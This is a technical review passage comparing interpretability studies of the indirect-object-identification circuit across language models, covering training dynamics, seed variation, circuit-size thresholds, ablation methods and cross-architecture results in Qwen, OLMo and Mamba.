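### Comparison with the 2024 results

Tigges and colleagues wrote that once models begin learning a task, their performance generally doesn't decrease. The dip is consistent with this if we count learning as starting after the lowest point. But Pythia prefers the repeated name during the dip because it has already learned to copy names, which makes it worse at IOI for a while.

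Their measurements included steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, so the dip should have been in their data. But one or two points at around −0.7 are easy to overlook or treat as noise on a curve that spans all of training and ends near +4.

The researchers' study of the circuit was less likely to reveal the cause of the dip. Copy scores rise whether the copying helps or hurts, and the path patching ratios were measured only from long after the dip. The researchers also set aside the early circuits, although a circuit that reproduced most of the logit difference at the lowest point of the dip would have been one that made the model prefer the wrong name.

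The two studies are therefore consistent on timing. Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to copying that starts slightly before performance rises. The later study changes the interpretation, because the arrival of copying heads alone doesn't explain the improvement. But it examines only a few checkpoints in detail and doesn't trace which heads feed which, so it can't show when the S-inhibition heads start steering the name movers. *Detection Without Suppression* offers a partial answer, reporting in its abstract that S-inhibition heads did not yet have large measurable effects during the dip.

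### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin don't know why Pythia learns harmful copying before suppression. They suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model can promote the repeated name. This fits the finding by McDougall and colleagues that copy suppression depends on an earlier prediction. Until something predicts "John", a suppression head has nothing to suppress, so training would do little to strengthen it.

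The training data could also determine the order. Copying a name that has just appeared is often right in ordinary text, while sentences in which the repeated name is wrong may be rarer. To test the effect of frequency, Dahiya and Blondin trained small eight-layer models on Wikipedia text and replaced a share of the sequences with IOI-like ones. They then tested the models on names that hadn't appeared in the added sequences:

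| Share of IOI-like sequences | Early in training | Final accuracy on new names |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | stays below chance | 28.3% |
| 5% | falls to 45.7%, then recovers | 90.3% |
| 15% | falls to 46.7%, then recovers | 91.0% |
| 30% | no dip | 75.7% |

This kind of experiment was needed to test Tigges and colleagues' frequency explanation, and the results partly support it. With 30% IOI-like text, the model was above chance by the first evaluation after training began, so more frequent examples led to earlier learning. The dips at 5% and 15% were much shallower than Pythia's, but they also appeared with two other seeds.

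Dahiya and Blondin also trained ten tiny models on sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of examples, the answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first, and the answer was the middle one. Accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance in all ten models before recovering. A common copying rule with a rarer exception is therefore enough to cause a dip, but this task almost guarantees one, since a model that learns the common rule first will get every exception wrong.

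Neither experiment shows that suppression depends on earlier copying. To test this, researchers would have to weaken copying during training and see whether suppression still develops. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) describes a suitable method, Hapax, which omits the loss on any token that an induction head could predict correctly. Models trained this way develop fewer and weaker induction heads. If suppression does depend on earlier copying, their suppressing heads should also be weaker or develop later, and their IOI dip should be shallower.

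## Repeated training runs with different seeds, and models trained only on this task

Most comparisons so far use one training run per model. If retraining GPT-2 small with a new seed sometimes produced a circuit without duplicate-token heads, their absence from Pythia 160M could be due to the seed rather than the model family. So before attributing a difference to the family, we need to know how much runs vary when only the seed changes.

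### How much attention heads vary in general

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this variation without choosing a particular task. They trained 50 copies of each of their two-, four- and eight-layer models and five copies of each version of GPT-2 small. For each head in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of every other copy with the most similar attention patterns on 100 prompts, then averaged these similarities. A score of 1 means that every copy has a head with the same attention patterns in that layer, though its index may differ.

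In one eight-layer model, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the eight- and twelve-layer models, the least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way through. In GPT-2 small, those are layers 4 to 8, where the IOI circuit has its induction and S-inhibition heads. We might expect these heads to vary more between seeds than the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3. But the score is based on whole attention patterns on general prompts, so two heads could have a low score and still do the same job in IOI.

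When Bali and colleagues replaced the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which applies weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) separately from the gradient update, the heads in their deeper models became more similar across seeds, with almost no change in performance. The residual stream was also more stable across seeds than the heads that write to it, so different sets of heads can apparently produce similar combined outputs.

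Individual neurons vary far more across seeds. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models with different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently activated on the same inputs. Some IOI-related changes seem to occur at more consistent times during training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that attention to the previous token starts to change around step 1,000 in every Pythia 14M seed. Dahiya and Blondin found the early dip in IOI accuracy in all nine of the reseeded 160M models they tested.

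### Swapping head outputs in six versions of GPT-2 small

He and colleagues compared seeds on IOI itself, using OpenAI's GPT-2 small and the five Mistral models of the same size. In each test, they ran a base prompt ("John gave") but replaced the outputs of chosen heads at END with those from a donor prompt ("Mary gave"). The swap succeeded if the model then scored John, the donor prompt's answer, above Mary.

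A set's success rate is the share of prompt pairs on which its swap succeeds. The **circuit size** is the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.9.

The 144 heads have too many subsets to test them all, so He and colleagues selected the 14 heads in each model whose individual swaps moved the logit difference furthest towards the donor's answer. They tested all 16,384 subsets of those 14 on 2,048 new prompt pairs, which took 33.6 million interventions per model. They also tested each of the 144 heads individually and all 10,296 pairs, so they couldn't have missed a circuit of one or two heads.

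| Model | Accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 0.9 | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 99.6% | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 3 | 4 |
| Alias | 99.2% | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 8.4, 10.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Battlestar | 98.9% | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 8.0, 10.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Caprica | 99.7% | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 8.7, 10.5 | 2 | 2 |
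| Darkmatter | 99.5% | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 8.6, 10.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Expanse | 99.8% | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 8.7, 9.0 | 2 | 2 |

In each Mistral model, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads passes 0.9. GPT-2 small's set size of four at 0.95 is less certain than the other sizes, because He and colleagues searched for sets of three only among its 14 selected heads.

### What the threshold does to the count

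Circuit size is a whole number, so a tiny difference in success rate can change it. Suppose the best pair of heads succeeds on 951 of 1,000 prompts in one model and on 949 in another, and three heads succeed on 990 in both. At a threshold of 0.95, the first model has a circuit size of two and the second has a circuit size of three.

Several of the real results are this close to the threshold. GPT-2 small's best three heads and Darkmatter's best pair both score 0.905, and Battlestar's best pair scores 0.907. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.91 would increase all three models' circuit sizes by one. With 2,048 prompt pairs, the margin of error on a rate of 0.905 is about 1.3 percentage points, so a fresh sample could also change the sizes. He et al. describe their sizes as exact, but only for the prompt pairs they used.

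Smaller samples make such mistakes more likely. He and colleagues simulated the common practice of scoring all candidate sets on one batch of prompts and reporting whether the best one passes. When the threshold was half a percentage point above the true best score, this procedure wrongly reported a pass 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. In Alias, the best pair's success rate crossed 0.95 twice during the second half of training:

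| Step | Success rate of the best pair | Size at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.958 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 0.937 | 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.944 | 3 |
| 350,000 | 0.940 | 3 |
| 400,000 | 0.963 | 2 |

Accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% throughout. The change in size is weak evidence that the circuit gained a head and later lost it, because the underlying rate moved by less than three percentage points, and at a threshold of 0.9 the size would have been two at all five checkpoints. He and colleagues also searched only the 14 heads they had selected in the finished model, so a pair that included another head might have passed 0.95 in the middle of this period.

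The difference between OpenAI's GPT-2 small and the Mistral models is much more robust. GPT-2 small's best pair of heads succeeds on fewer than half the prompts, while every Mistral model has a pair that succeeds on more than 90%. At any threshold from 0.47 to 0.99, GPT-2 small needs at least one more head than each of the five Mistral models.

### Which heads the swaps find

A circuit size of three doesn't conflict with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues described, because the swaps identify only the heads that carry enough information at END to change the answer. Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads act at earlier positions, which the swaps don't change. GPT-2 small's copy suppression heads act at END, but they lower the correct name's logit, so swapping in their donor outputs would push the model away from the donor's answer.

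All three heads in GPT-2 small's smallest set are S-inhibition heads, which fits how the circuit works. Swapping one name mover makes that head write "John", but the others still write "Mary". The S-inhibition heads feed the queries of the name movers, so swapping their outputs redirects several name movers at once. The base prompt also contains "John", so the redirected heads can copy the right name.

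This is a good confirmation of the original analysis by a different method. The 14 selected heads include all four S-inhibition heads, and three heads drawn at random from the 14 would all be S-inhibition heads only about 1% of the time. The other selected heads match the published circuit less closely. They include 6.1, 9.3 and 9.5, which aren't in the circuit, and leave out 9.6, one of the circuit's three name movers.

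The five Mistral models share a different pattern, with one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. Head numbers have no meaning across runs, so the layers are more informative than the fact that 8.7 appears in both Caprica and Expanse. Layer 8 is one of the two layers with S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, so the layer-8 heads may have the same role, but He and colleagues didn't classify them.

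Dahiya and Blondin called the later heads in Alias and Battlestar, 10.10 and 10.7, suppressing heads, which is a clue to what they do. A head that lowers the repeated name's score would have a large effect when swapped, because it would stop lowering John's score and start lowering Mary's. It would also resemble head 8.9 in Pythia 160M and head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium more than the harmful copy suppression heads in OpenAI's GPT-2 small.

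If the Mistral models do rely on a helpful suppressing head, the training setup seems a likelier cause than the seed, because all five differ from OpenAI's model in the same direction. The relevant difference in setup is perhaps the extra scaling, which divides the attention scores in layer *l* by *l* + 1. But there is only one OpenAI run, so the seed could still be the cause. If all six models had come from the same setup and exactly one needed three heads, there would be a one in six chance that it was OpenAI's. Training more copies without the extra scaling would help distinguish the two explanations. Stanford CRFM made the scaling optional in its code, and its crashes occurred in 16-bit arithmetic, so full-precision runs without the scaling should be possible.

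He and colleagues also measured IOI circuit sizes in seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. These models have too many heads for the same exhaustive test, so the researchers searched for promising sets of heads and used statistical tests to bound the circuit size. At a threshold of 0.9, the bounds give exactly three heads for SmolLM2 360M, three or four for Qwen2.5 0.5B, and two to seven for Qwen2.5 7B. A size of three heads is within the bounds for all seven models, so these results give no evidence that circuit size depends on family or scale.

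None of these swaps tests which heads feed into which others. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the path patching in runs that differ only in seed. The PolyPythias provide such runs, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) has already used the ten Pythia 410M runs to study the circuit for subject-verb agreement.

### Tiny models trained only on IOI

Training on ordinary text may give a model more machinery than IOI needs. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, looked for a lower limit by training very small models on a symbolic version of the task and nothing else. Each sequence has a start marker, two names, a repeat of one name, a separator and the answer:

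- John, Mary, John, separator → Mary
- John, Mary, Mary, separator → John

With six names, there are 60 possible sequences. The models have no MLPs or normalisation, and the residual stream has only eight numbers at each position.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails, with about 50% probability on each name in the prompt |
| 1 | 2 | 100% accuracy |
| 2 | 1 | similar to two heads in one layer |

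A single head has trouble with this task. If it raises each name's score in proportion to the attention that name receives, it must give Mary's one position more weight than John's two combined to answer "John, Mary, John" correctly. To answer "John, Mary, Mary", it must give John's one position more weight than Mary's two combined. The head always attends from the same separator, so its relative weights depend only on the name and position, and no set of weights can meet both requirements. If the head lowered the scores instead, Mary would score higher than John in the first sequence, but the four names missing from the prompt would score higher than both.

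In Adhikari's one-layer model, two heads perform the task together. One attends to both names in the first part of the sequence and raises both names' logits. The other attends mainly to the repeated name and the correct one, and it raises the correct name's logit and lowers the repeated name's by roughly the same amount. To use invented numbers, if Mary is the correct name, the first head might add 2 to both Mary and John, and the second might add 2 to Mary and subtract 2 from John, for totals of 4 and 0. In the actual model, the second head's output also has a component that raises both names.

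The two-layer model works in steps, more like GPT-2 small. Its first head gathers information at the position of the repeated name, and its second head reads mostly from that position when it predicts the answer. To test the connection between the heads, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from each of the second head's inputs in turn. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points for the queries, 93 for the values and 27 for the keys. Queries and values are also the main routes in GPT-2 small's circuit. But a model guessing between the two names would still be right about half the time, so a fall to almost zero means the subtraction did more than remove useful information.

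These results show that the basic logic of IOI doesn't require seven classes of head. Copying both names and suppressing the repeated one is enough, with no separate duplicate-token, induction or S-inhibition heads. The comparison with the Mistral models is limited, however, because Adhikari's two heads are the model's only attention heads, whereas the pairs in the Mistral models depend on many other heads that keep running during the swap.

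The symbolic task is also much easier than the original, in which GPT-2 small has to handle many more names, at varying positions. In the symbolic task, the names always occupy the same positions, and the one-layer, two-head model reached only about 70% accuracy when Adhikari trained it without position information. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so no unseen name pairs were left for a test. The models have more than 400 weights, so perfect accuracy alone can't rule out memorisation, although the regular attention patterns suggest that the two-head model learned a rule.

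Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be more complex than necessary because the models learn many tasks at once. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of using a simple symbolic task, because it reduced the number of tasks and simplified the task at the same time. A fairer test would be to train small models only on full English IOI sentences, with some names and templates held out, and see which head classes appear.

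## Comparisons across model families and architectures

Models from different developers differ in training text, tokenizer and architecture as well as random seed. Finding the IOI circuit in several families would be better evidence of universality than finding it in several copies of GPT-2 small trained from different seeds. The results so far conflict. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, found nearly the same circuit in an English, a Chinese and a multilingual model, whereas Xu found that a different type of head mattered most in each of three models. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the researchers chose and tested the heads.

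### Three models with about 1 billion active parameters

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, introduced a procedure that selects heads by where they attend, removes them as a group, and compares the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. Xu then applied it to IOI in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, using 500 prompts built from one template much like the "Mary and John" example. A head could qualify in four ways:

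- **Previous-token:** it attends to the token just before at least 100 times as strongly as to an average other position.
- **Induction:** it attends to the token after a previous copy at least 50 times as strongly.
- **Name mover:** at END, it has one of the five highest ratios of attention to IO over attention to S1 or S2, whichever is larger.
- **S-inhibition:** at END, it gives S1 or S2 at least 10% of its attention and at least twice as much as IO. Xu kept the five heads with the most attention to S.

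To remove a head, Xu replaced its output with its average over the prompts. The table gives the change in whole-vocabulary accuracy, in percentage points. The figures for random heads are means and standard deviations over ten sets.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
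| Five name-mover candidates | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random heads from their layers | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Five S-inhibition candidates | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random heads from their layers | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

Xu concludes that Pythia depends mainly on previous-token heads, OLMo on S-inhibition heads and OLMoE on name movers. Comparisons with random sets of heads support the OLMo and OLMoE results, although OLMo's name-mover candidates did no more damage than many of the random sets.

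The largest effect, 82 points in Pythia, has no ten-set control. Xu warns that such controls are unreliable for heads in the first two layers, because removing almost any heads there does damage, and Pythia's previous-token heads start in layer 1. But general damage is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because removing the same heads did not lower Pythia's score on the greater-than task and lowered it by only 6 points on a task that matches people to cities. It did lower the score by 28 points on continuing sequences such as the days of the week.

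Previous-token heads also provide input to the induction heads in the original circuit, so their importance in Pythia is expected. However, removing the induction heads lowers the score by only one point, which is odd. The 50-fold threshold may have missed the induction heads used for IOI, or duplicate-token heads may be able to replace them. The previous-token heads might also act by another route, which path patching could reveal.

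### Predicting a name and picking the right one

Whole-vocabulary accuracy depends both on whether a model predicts a name at all and on which name it prefers. Before Xu removed anything, all three models scored IO above S on at least 99.6% of prompts. OLMoE's 26-point gain after Xu removed its previous-token heads must therefore come from names overtaking other words, such as "the", rather than from better choices between the names. The same is true of Pythia's 7-point gain without its name-mover candidates.

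In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition candidates barely changed accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu interprets this as a separate effect on the margin between the names. But the logit difference is the usual measure of IOI, and on that measure OLMoE depends heavily on heads that attend to the repeated name. So in all three models, removing such heads substantially reduces accuracy or the logit difference. Xu doesn't give the logit difference for most of the other removals, so we can't use it to rank the head types.

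### Do name movers matter in Pythia?

Xu calls the name-mover candidates in Pythia 1B correlates, which have the expected attention pattern but don't cause the behaviour. Tigges and colleagues, however, attributed more than 70% of the direct effect on the logits to name movers and copy suppression heads in four other sizes of Pythia. Both could be right, since the results are for different model sizes, but differences in method could also explain the conflict.

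Tigges and colleagues required a name mover to copy names, whereas Xu looked only at attention. A head can attend to the correct name but lower its score, as Haklay and colleagues report for head 9.1 in Pythia 160M. If Xu's five heads include one like it, removing all five would eliminate effects that lower the correct name's score along with effects that raise it.

The ratio Xu used, attention on IO divided by attention on S, has no minimum level of attention. A head with 2% of its attention on IO and 0.1% on S would score 20, about the same as head 13.1, Pythia's top name-mover candidate. Head 13.1 may not be a name mover at all, since Xu found that in the city-matching task it mainly attends to the first token of the prompt, and that removing it improved accuracy by at least 13 points.

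Another difference is that path patching to the logits measures direct effects, whereas removing heads lets other heads compensate, as happens with GPT-2 small's name movers. We would therefore expect removal to have a small effect even if Xu's candidates are real name movers.

Xu's joint removal suggests that some compensation occurs. If the effects simply added up, removing both the name-mover and the S-inhibition candidates would cause a drop of 26 points (33 minus 7). The actual drop was 53 points, and the logit difference fell from +4.00 to −0.47, so the repeated name had a slightly higher logit. The name-mover candidates evidently contribute something when the S-inhibition candidates are missing, which is hard to reconcile with calling them mere correlates.

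Removing the whole late-layer set of name-mover candidates still raised accuracy, by 8 points, so the compensation can't simply come from spare heads with the same attention pattern. The MLPs or heads that attend less selectively could be taking over. Xu also reports no random control for this joint removal of ten of the model's 128 heads. Measuring each candidate's direct effect and the logit difference after each removal would show how much of the conflict remains.

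### The missing head 11.0

Head 11.0 is the strongest suppressing head that Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia 1B, although the model still prefers the right name on 99% of prompts without it. The head places 52.7% of its attention on S2. Xu lists five S-inhibition candidates in the same model. The top candidate, 12.1, places 50% of its attention on S, and the other four (9.1, 8.7, 12.4 and 9.6) place less. Head 11.0 would rank first on Xu's list by attention to S alone, but it isn't one of the five.

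The rule about IO could explain this. Head 11.0 would fail the rule if it placed more than about 26% of its attention on IO, which is possible because 47% of its attention goes to tokens other than S2. Neither study reports how much goes to IO. The studies also used different prompts, which may have changed the head's attention. Whatever the reason, Xu's test left the strongest known suppressing head in place, so the 33-point loss probably understates how much Pythia 1B relies on heads that attend to the repeated name.

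Xu's S-inhibition category may also include copy suppression heads, since both types can attend from END to S2. Xu describes the OLMo heads as reducing the repeated name's logit, which is closer to copy suppression.

Layer numbers are a partial check on the candidates, because a head can affect only heads in later layers. Three of OLMoE's five S-inhibition candidates are in layer 13, but its name-mover candidates are all in layers 9 to 12. In Pythia 1B, S-inhibition candidates 12.1 and 12.4 come after four of the five name-mover candidates. Many of the S-inhibition candidates therefore can't play that role as Wang and colleagues defined it, at least not on the name movers that Xu identified. They may be helpful suppressing heads like 8.9 in Pythia 160M.

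### Pythia and Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh ranked the heads on 20 sentences by how much the logit difference fell when each was set to zero, then removed them in that order on 500 sentences until the logit difference had fallen by 80%.

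| Model | Logit difference | Removals for 80% damage | Query heads affected | Layer of top head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.290 | 5 | 5 of 144 | 8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.408 | 2 | 2 of 384 | 12 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.546 | 3 | 3 of 1,024 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.389 | 1 | 7 of 336 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.368 | 1 | 6 of 336 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.791 | 1 | 7 of 784 | 0 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates the circuit in a single head, and that attention design matters more than model size. A simpler explanation may be that removing one set of shared values disables every head that uses it. A single removal in Qwen2.5 therefore affects six or seven heads (fourth column, calculated from the number of heads in each group). In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the five highest-ranked heads, 0.6 to 0.10, all belong to one group.

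Pythia 1.4B loses 80% of its logit difference when the intervention affects two heads, while Qwen2.5 1.5B loses that much when it affects six. Only in Pythia 160M is the number of heads close to that in the Qwen models. He et al. swapped the outputs of individual heads in Qwen2.5 0.5B and had to swap three or four to change the answer, so their results don't suggest a one-head circuit either.

Another problem is that the top heads in the two larger Qwen models are in layer 0, the first layer, where removing heads can corrupt the input to everything that follows. Setting all the heads in that layer to zero also cut these models' accuracy at recalling facts by more than 90%. Venkatesh's control removed a random head from a middle layer, so it doesn't test whether removing other layer-0 heads would do similar damage. Xu ran that test on the sequence task in OLMo 1B, and removing five random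 layer-0 heads lowered performance by an average of 57.5 points.

After the removal, Qwen2.5 1.5B prefers the repeated name, with a logit difference of −1.03. This could reflect the loss of a specific IOI mechanism, or damage severe enough that the model favours whichever name occurs more often. The result for Qwen2.5 0.5B is more informative because its top group is in the last layer, so removing it can't disrupt later heads. That removal changes the logit difference from 0.389 to −0.146.

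Even a clear difference between the families wouldn't show that grouped-query attention caused it. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

Venkatesh's top head in Pythia 160M is 8.9, the helpful copy suppression head that Tigges and colleagues and Dahiya and Blondin had each already found by other methods. But the next four heads (7.11, 3.3, 1.6 and 11.3) aren't in the published 14-head circuit.

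### Conflicting baselines

Both Xu and Venkatesh report surprisingly poor performance for a model that does well in other studies. Zhang and colleagues, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also give figures for GPT-2 small.

| Model | Study | IO above S | IO top of vocabulary | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Wang and colleagues | 99.3% | – | 3.56 |
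| GPT-2 small | Zhang and colleagues | 99.5% | 97.5% | – |
| GPT-2 small | Mueller and colleagues | – | 92% | – |
| GPT-2 small | Xu | 57% | 13% | – |
| Pythia 160M | Dahiya and Blondin | – | – | 3.79 |
| Pythia 160M | Venkatesh | – | – | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B | Dahiya and Blondin | – | – | 3.23 |
| Pythia 1B | Xu | 99.8% | 90.4% | 4.00 |

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7% and treats about 80% as normal for GPT-2 small. These figures are plausible if an answer counted as correct only when the indirect object (IO) was the top prediction in the whole vocabulary, since that score depends on how likely the prompt makes a name as the next word.

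The same explanation doesn't work for Xu's 57%, because that figure comes from comparing only the two names. The wording of the prompts is also an unlikely cause, because Xu's template is almost the same as the original. A fault in the scoring would fit better. Suppose Xu's code scored 14% of the prompts correctly and gave random results on the rest. GPT-2 small would then appear to prefer IO on about 57% of prompts (0.14 × 99% + 0.86 × 50%) and to rank it first on about 13%, which are the two figures Xu reports. Xu chose words that are single tokens for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, but doesn't mention checking them with GPT-2's tokenizer. This is only a guess at the cause, but rerunning the baseline would easily test it.

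GPT-2 small's low score made it seem unable to do the task, so Xu didn't use it to check the attention rules. Researchers know its IOI heads better than any other model's, so it could have shown whether the rules select real name movers and S-inhibition heads.

Venkatesh measured a baseline logit difference of 0.29 for Pythia 160M, less than a tenth of the 3.79 that Dahiya and Blondin measured. A difference of 0.29 makes the right name about 1.3 times as probable as the wrong one, while 3.79 makes it about 44 times as probable. Venkatesh's other two Pythia baselines are also below 0.6, while two separate studies measured 3.2 and 4.0 for Pythia 1B. The discrepancy therefore probably comes from the sentences or the scoring, not from one unusual model. Venkatesh took sentences from a public collection of 26 million and kept those in which both names are single tokens.

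The baseline logit difference is so low that a fall of 0.23 counts as 80% damage. Removing head 8.9 lowered the logit difference by 0.108 in Venkatesh's test and by 2.66 in Dahiya and Blondin's. Effects as small as Venkatesh's are easy to confuse with noise when the ranking uses only 20 sentences, so the figure of five heads for Pythia 160M isn't reliable.

### Path patching in Chinese and multilingual models

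Zhang and colleagues used the original method of path patching followed by tests of what each head does. They translated 15 English templates and the names into Chinese with ChatGPT, and native speakers checked the translations. The sentence structure is almost identical in the two languages, so the experiment mainly tests whether different words and training text lead to a different circuit.

The multilingual model BLOOM-560M preferred the correct name on 100% of English prompts and 95% of Chinese ones. A method that needs no alternative prompt measured how often each head made a large contribution to the residual stream. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English past-tense task. Path patching then identified mostly the same heads in both languages, with the same roles as in GPT-2 small. Because both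 languages were tested in the same model, the head numbers are comparable, and the match covers head identity as well as role.

The comparison between separately trained models is more relevant to universality. CPM-distilled, a compressed version of a Chinese language model, has the same architecture as GPT-2 small. It is weaker at the task and ranks the correct name above the other name on 84.5% of prompts and first overall on 57.5%. Zhang and colleagues still found heads in it that play the main roles of the original circuit. Heads 8.9 and 9.10 copy the correct name, and 11.7 copies both names. When the researchers removed the S-inhibition head 7.0, the name movers raised both names instead of favouring the correct one.

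The main difference is in suppression. Zhang and colleagues found no head in CPM like the harmful ones in GPT-2 small. Instead, CPM's head 11.2 helps by lowering the repeated name. It gets its information directly from the duplicate-token heads rather than through S-inhibition heads. Pythia and GPT-2 Medium have a similar split between suppressing heads and name movers. There is therefore evidence from three developers' models for a separate branch that suppresses the repeated name, though OpenAI's GPT-2 small, the usual reference model, seems to lack one.

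This study's evidence for a shared circuit is stronger than Xu's evidence against one, because Zhang and colleagues tested what the heads write and how they are connected. But like the GPT-2 Medium analysis, the study could have missed routes outside the known circuit. It also doesn't report how much of the total effect the labelled heads explain, so the circuits could be similar in outline but differ in how much each role contributes.

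*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) provides 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, which researchers could use to repeat the comparison in more languages.

### Qwen, Gemma and Llama in the MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers more recent model families, but its purpose is to compare methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues tested IOI in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The correct name was the top prediction on 99% of prompts in Qwen, 83% in Gemma and 71% in Llama. Llama, the largest model, has the lowest accuracy of the three, perhaps because it often predicts a word other than a name, as OLMoE does.

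For each method, Mueller and colleagues built circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. They measured how far each circuit's logit difference was from the full model's and averaged the gap across sizes to get a score, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
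| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

In all four models, EAP-IG found a small share of the connections that reproduces the behaviour. It is less clear how small that share is, because the score is an average that gives little weight to the smallest circuits. If every circuit with up to 2% of the connections failed completely and every larger one matched perfectly, the score would still be about 0.03, close to the perfect score of 0. Mueller and colleagues also didn't identify what the heads do, so the four circuits could work quite differently.

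Measuring the effect of each connection exactly, as in the last row of the table, worked very well in GPT-2 small but poorly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together. Path patching also changes one route at a time, so if the second explanation is right, a path patching search that succeeded in GPT-2 small could miss much of the circuit in a model with more redundancy.

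The benchmark also tests whether methods can separate the token and position signals in the S-inhibition heads, but only in GPT-2 small, using the four heads from the original study. When Mueller and colleagues assigned each whole head to one signal, the best split assigned the position signal to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the token signal to 8.10. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding in *Talking Heads* that the main component of 8.10 controls which position a name mover avoids. Head 8.10 may carry both signals, which would be consistent with the finding that splits between parts of heads fit better than splits between whole heads. Mueller and colleagues invited others to look for the corresponding heads in Qwen, Gemma and Llama. A later competition based on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), found that combining several methods improved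 the circuits, but it also compared methods, not head roles.

### A partial circuit in Mamba

Mamba is a language model without attention heads. It carries information forward in a hidden state that it updates at each token. Every layer also has a short convolution, which mixes a token's representation with those of the tokens just before it. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 48-layer version with 370 million parameters. Like Pythia, this version was trained on the Pile, so the two differ more in architecture than in training data.

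Ensign and Garriga-Alonso considered the usual two-name prompts too simple and used three names. One prompt begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office" and then has Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace. The answer is "Lucas", and the model got about 96% of such prompts right. To find where it combines information from different positions, they replaced the inputs to every layer's convolution with values from a prompt with a different answer. They then restored the layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were in every resulting set, and they always restored layer 39 first. Layer 0 was needed in only 18% of cases.

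Further patching showed that the convolution in layer 39 moves each name one position forward, so the hidden state picks up "Isaac" at the comma that follows it. The layer then carries the information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could control that answer more than 95% of the time by subtracting the average representation of one name at layer 39 and adding that of another.

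These averages also worked when the researchers moved them among the first three name positions, but they worked much less well when moved between those positions and the last two, where names appear for the second time. Layer 39 therefore receives different representations for first and second mentions. Its convolution reaches back only two tokens, too few to tell whether a name is a repeat, so an earlier layer must supply that information. This resembles the duplicate detection in GPT-2 small, although nobody has traced how Mamba detects repeats.

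The two models may use position differently. In GPT-2 small, the signal for where the repeated name first appeared has more influence than the signal for which name it is. In Mamba, moving a name's representation between the first three positions did little harm, which suggests that layer 39 doesn't rely on where the name was. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso caution that other parts of the model might instead correct for the wrong position.

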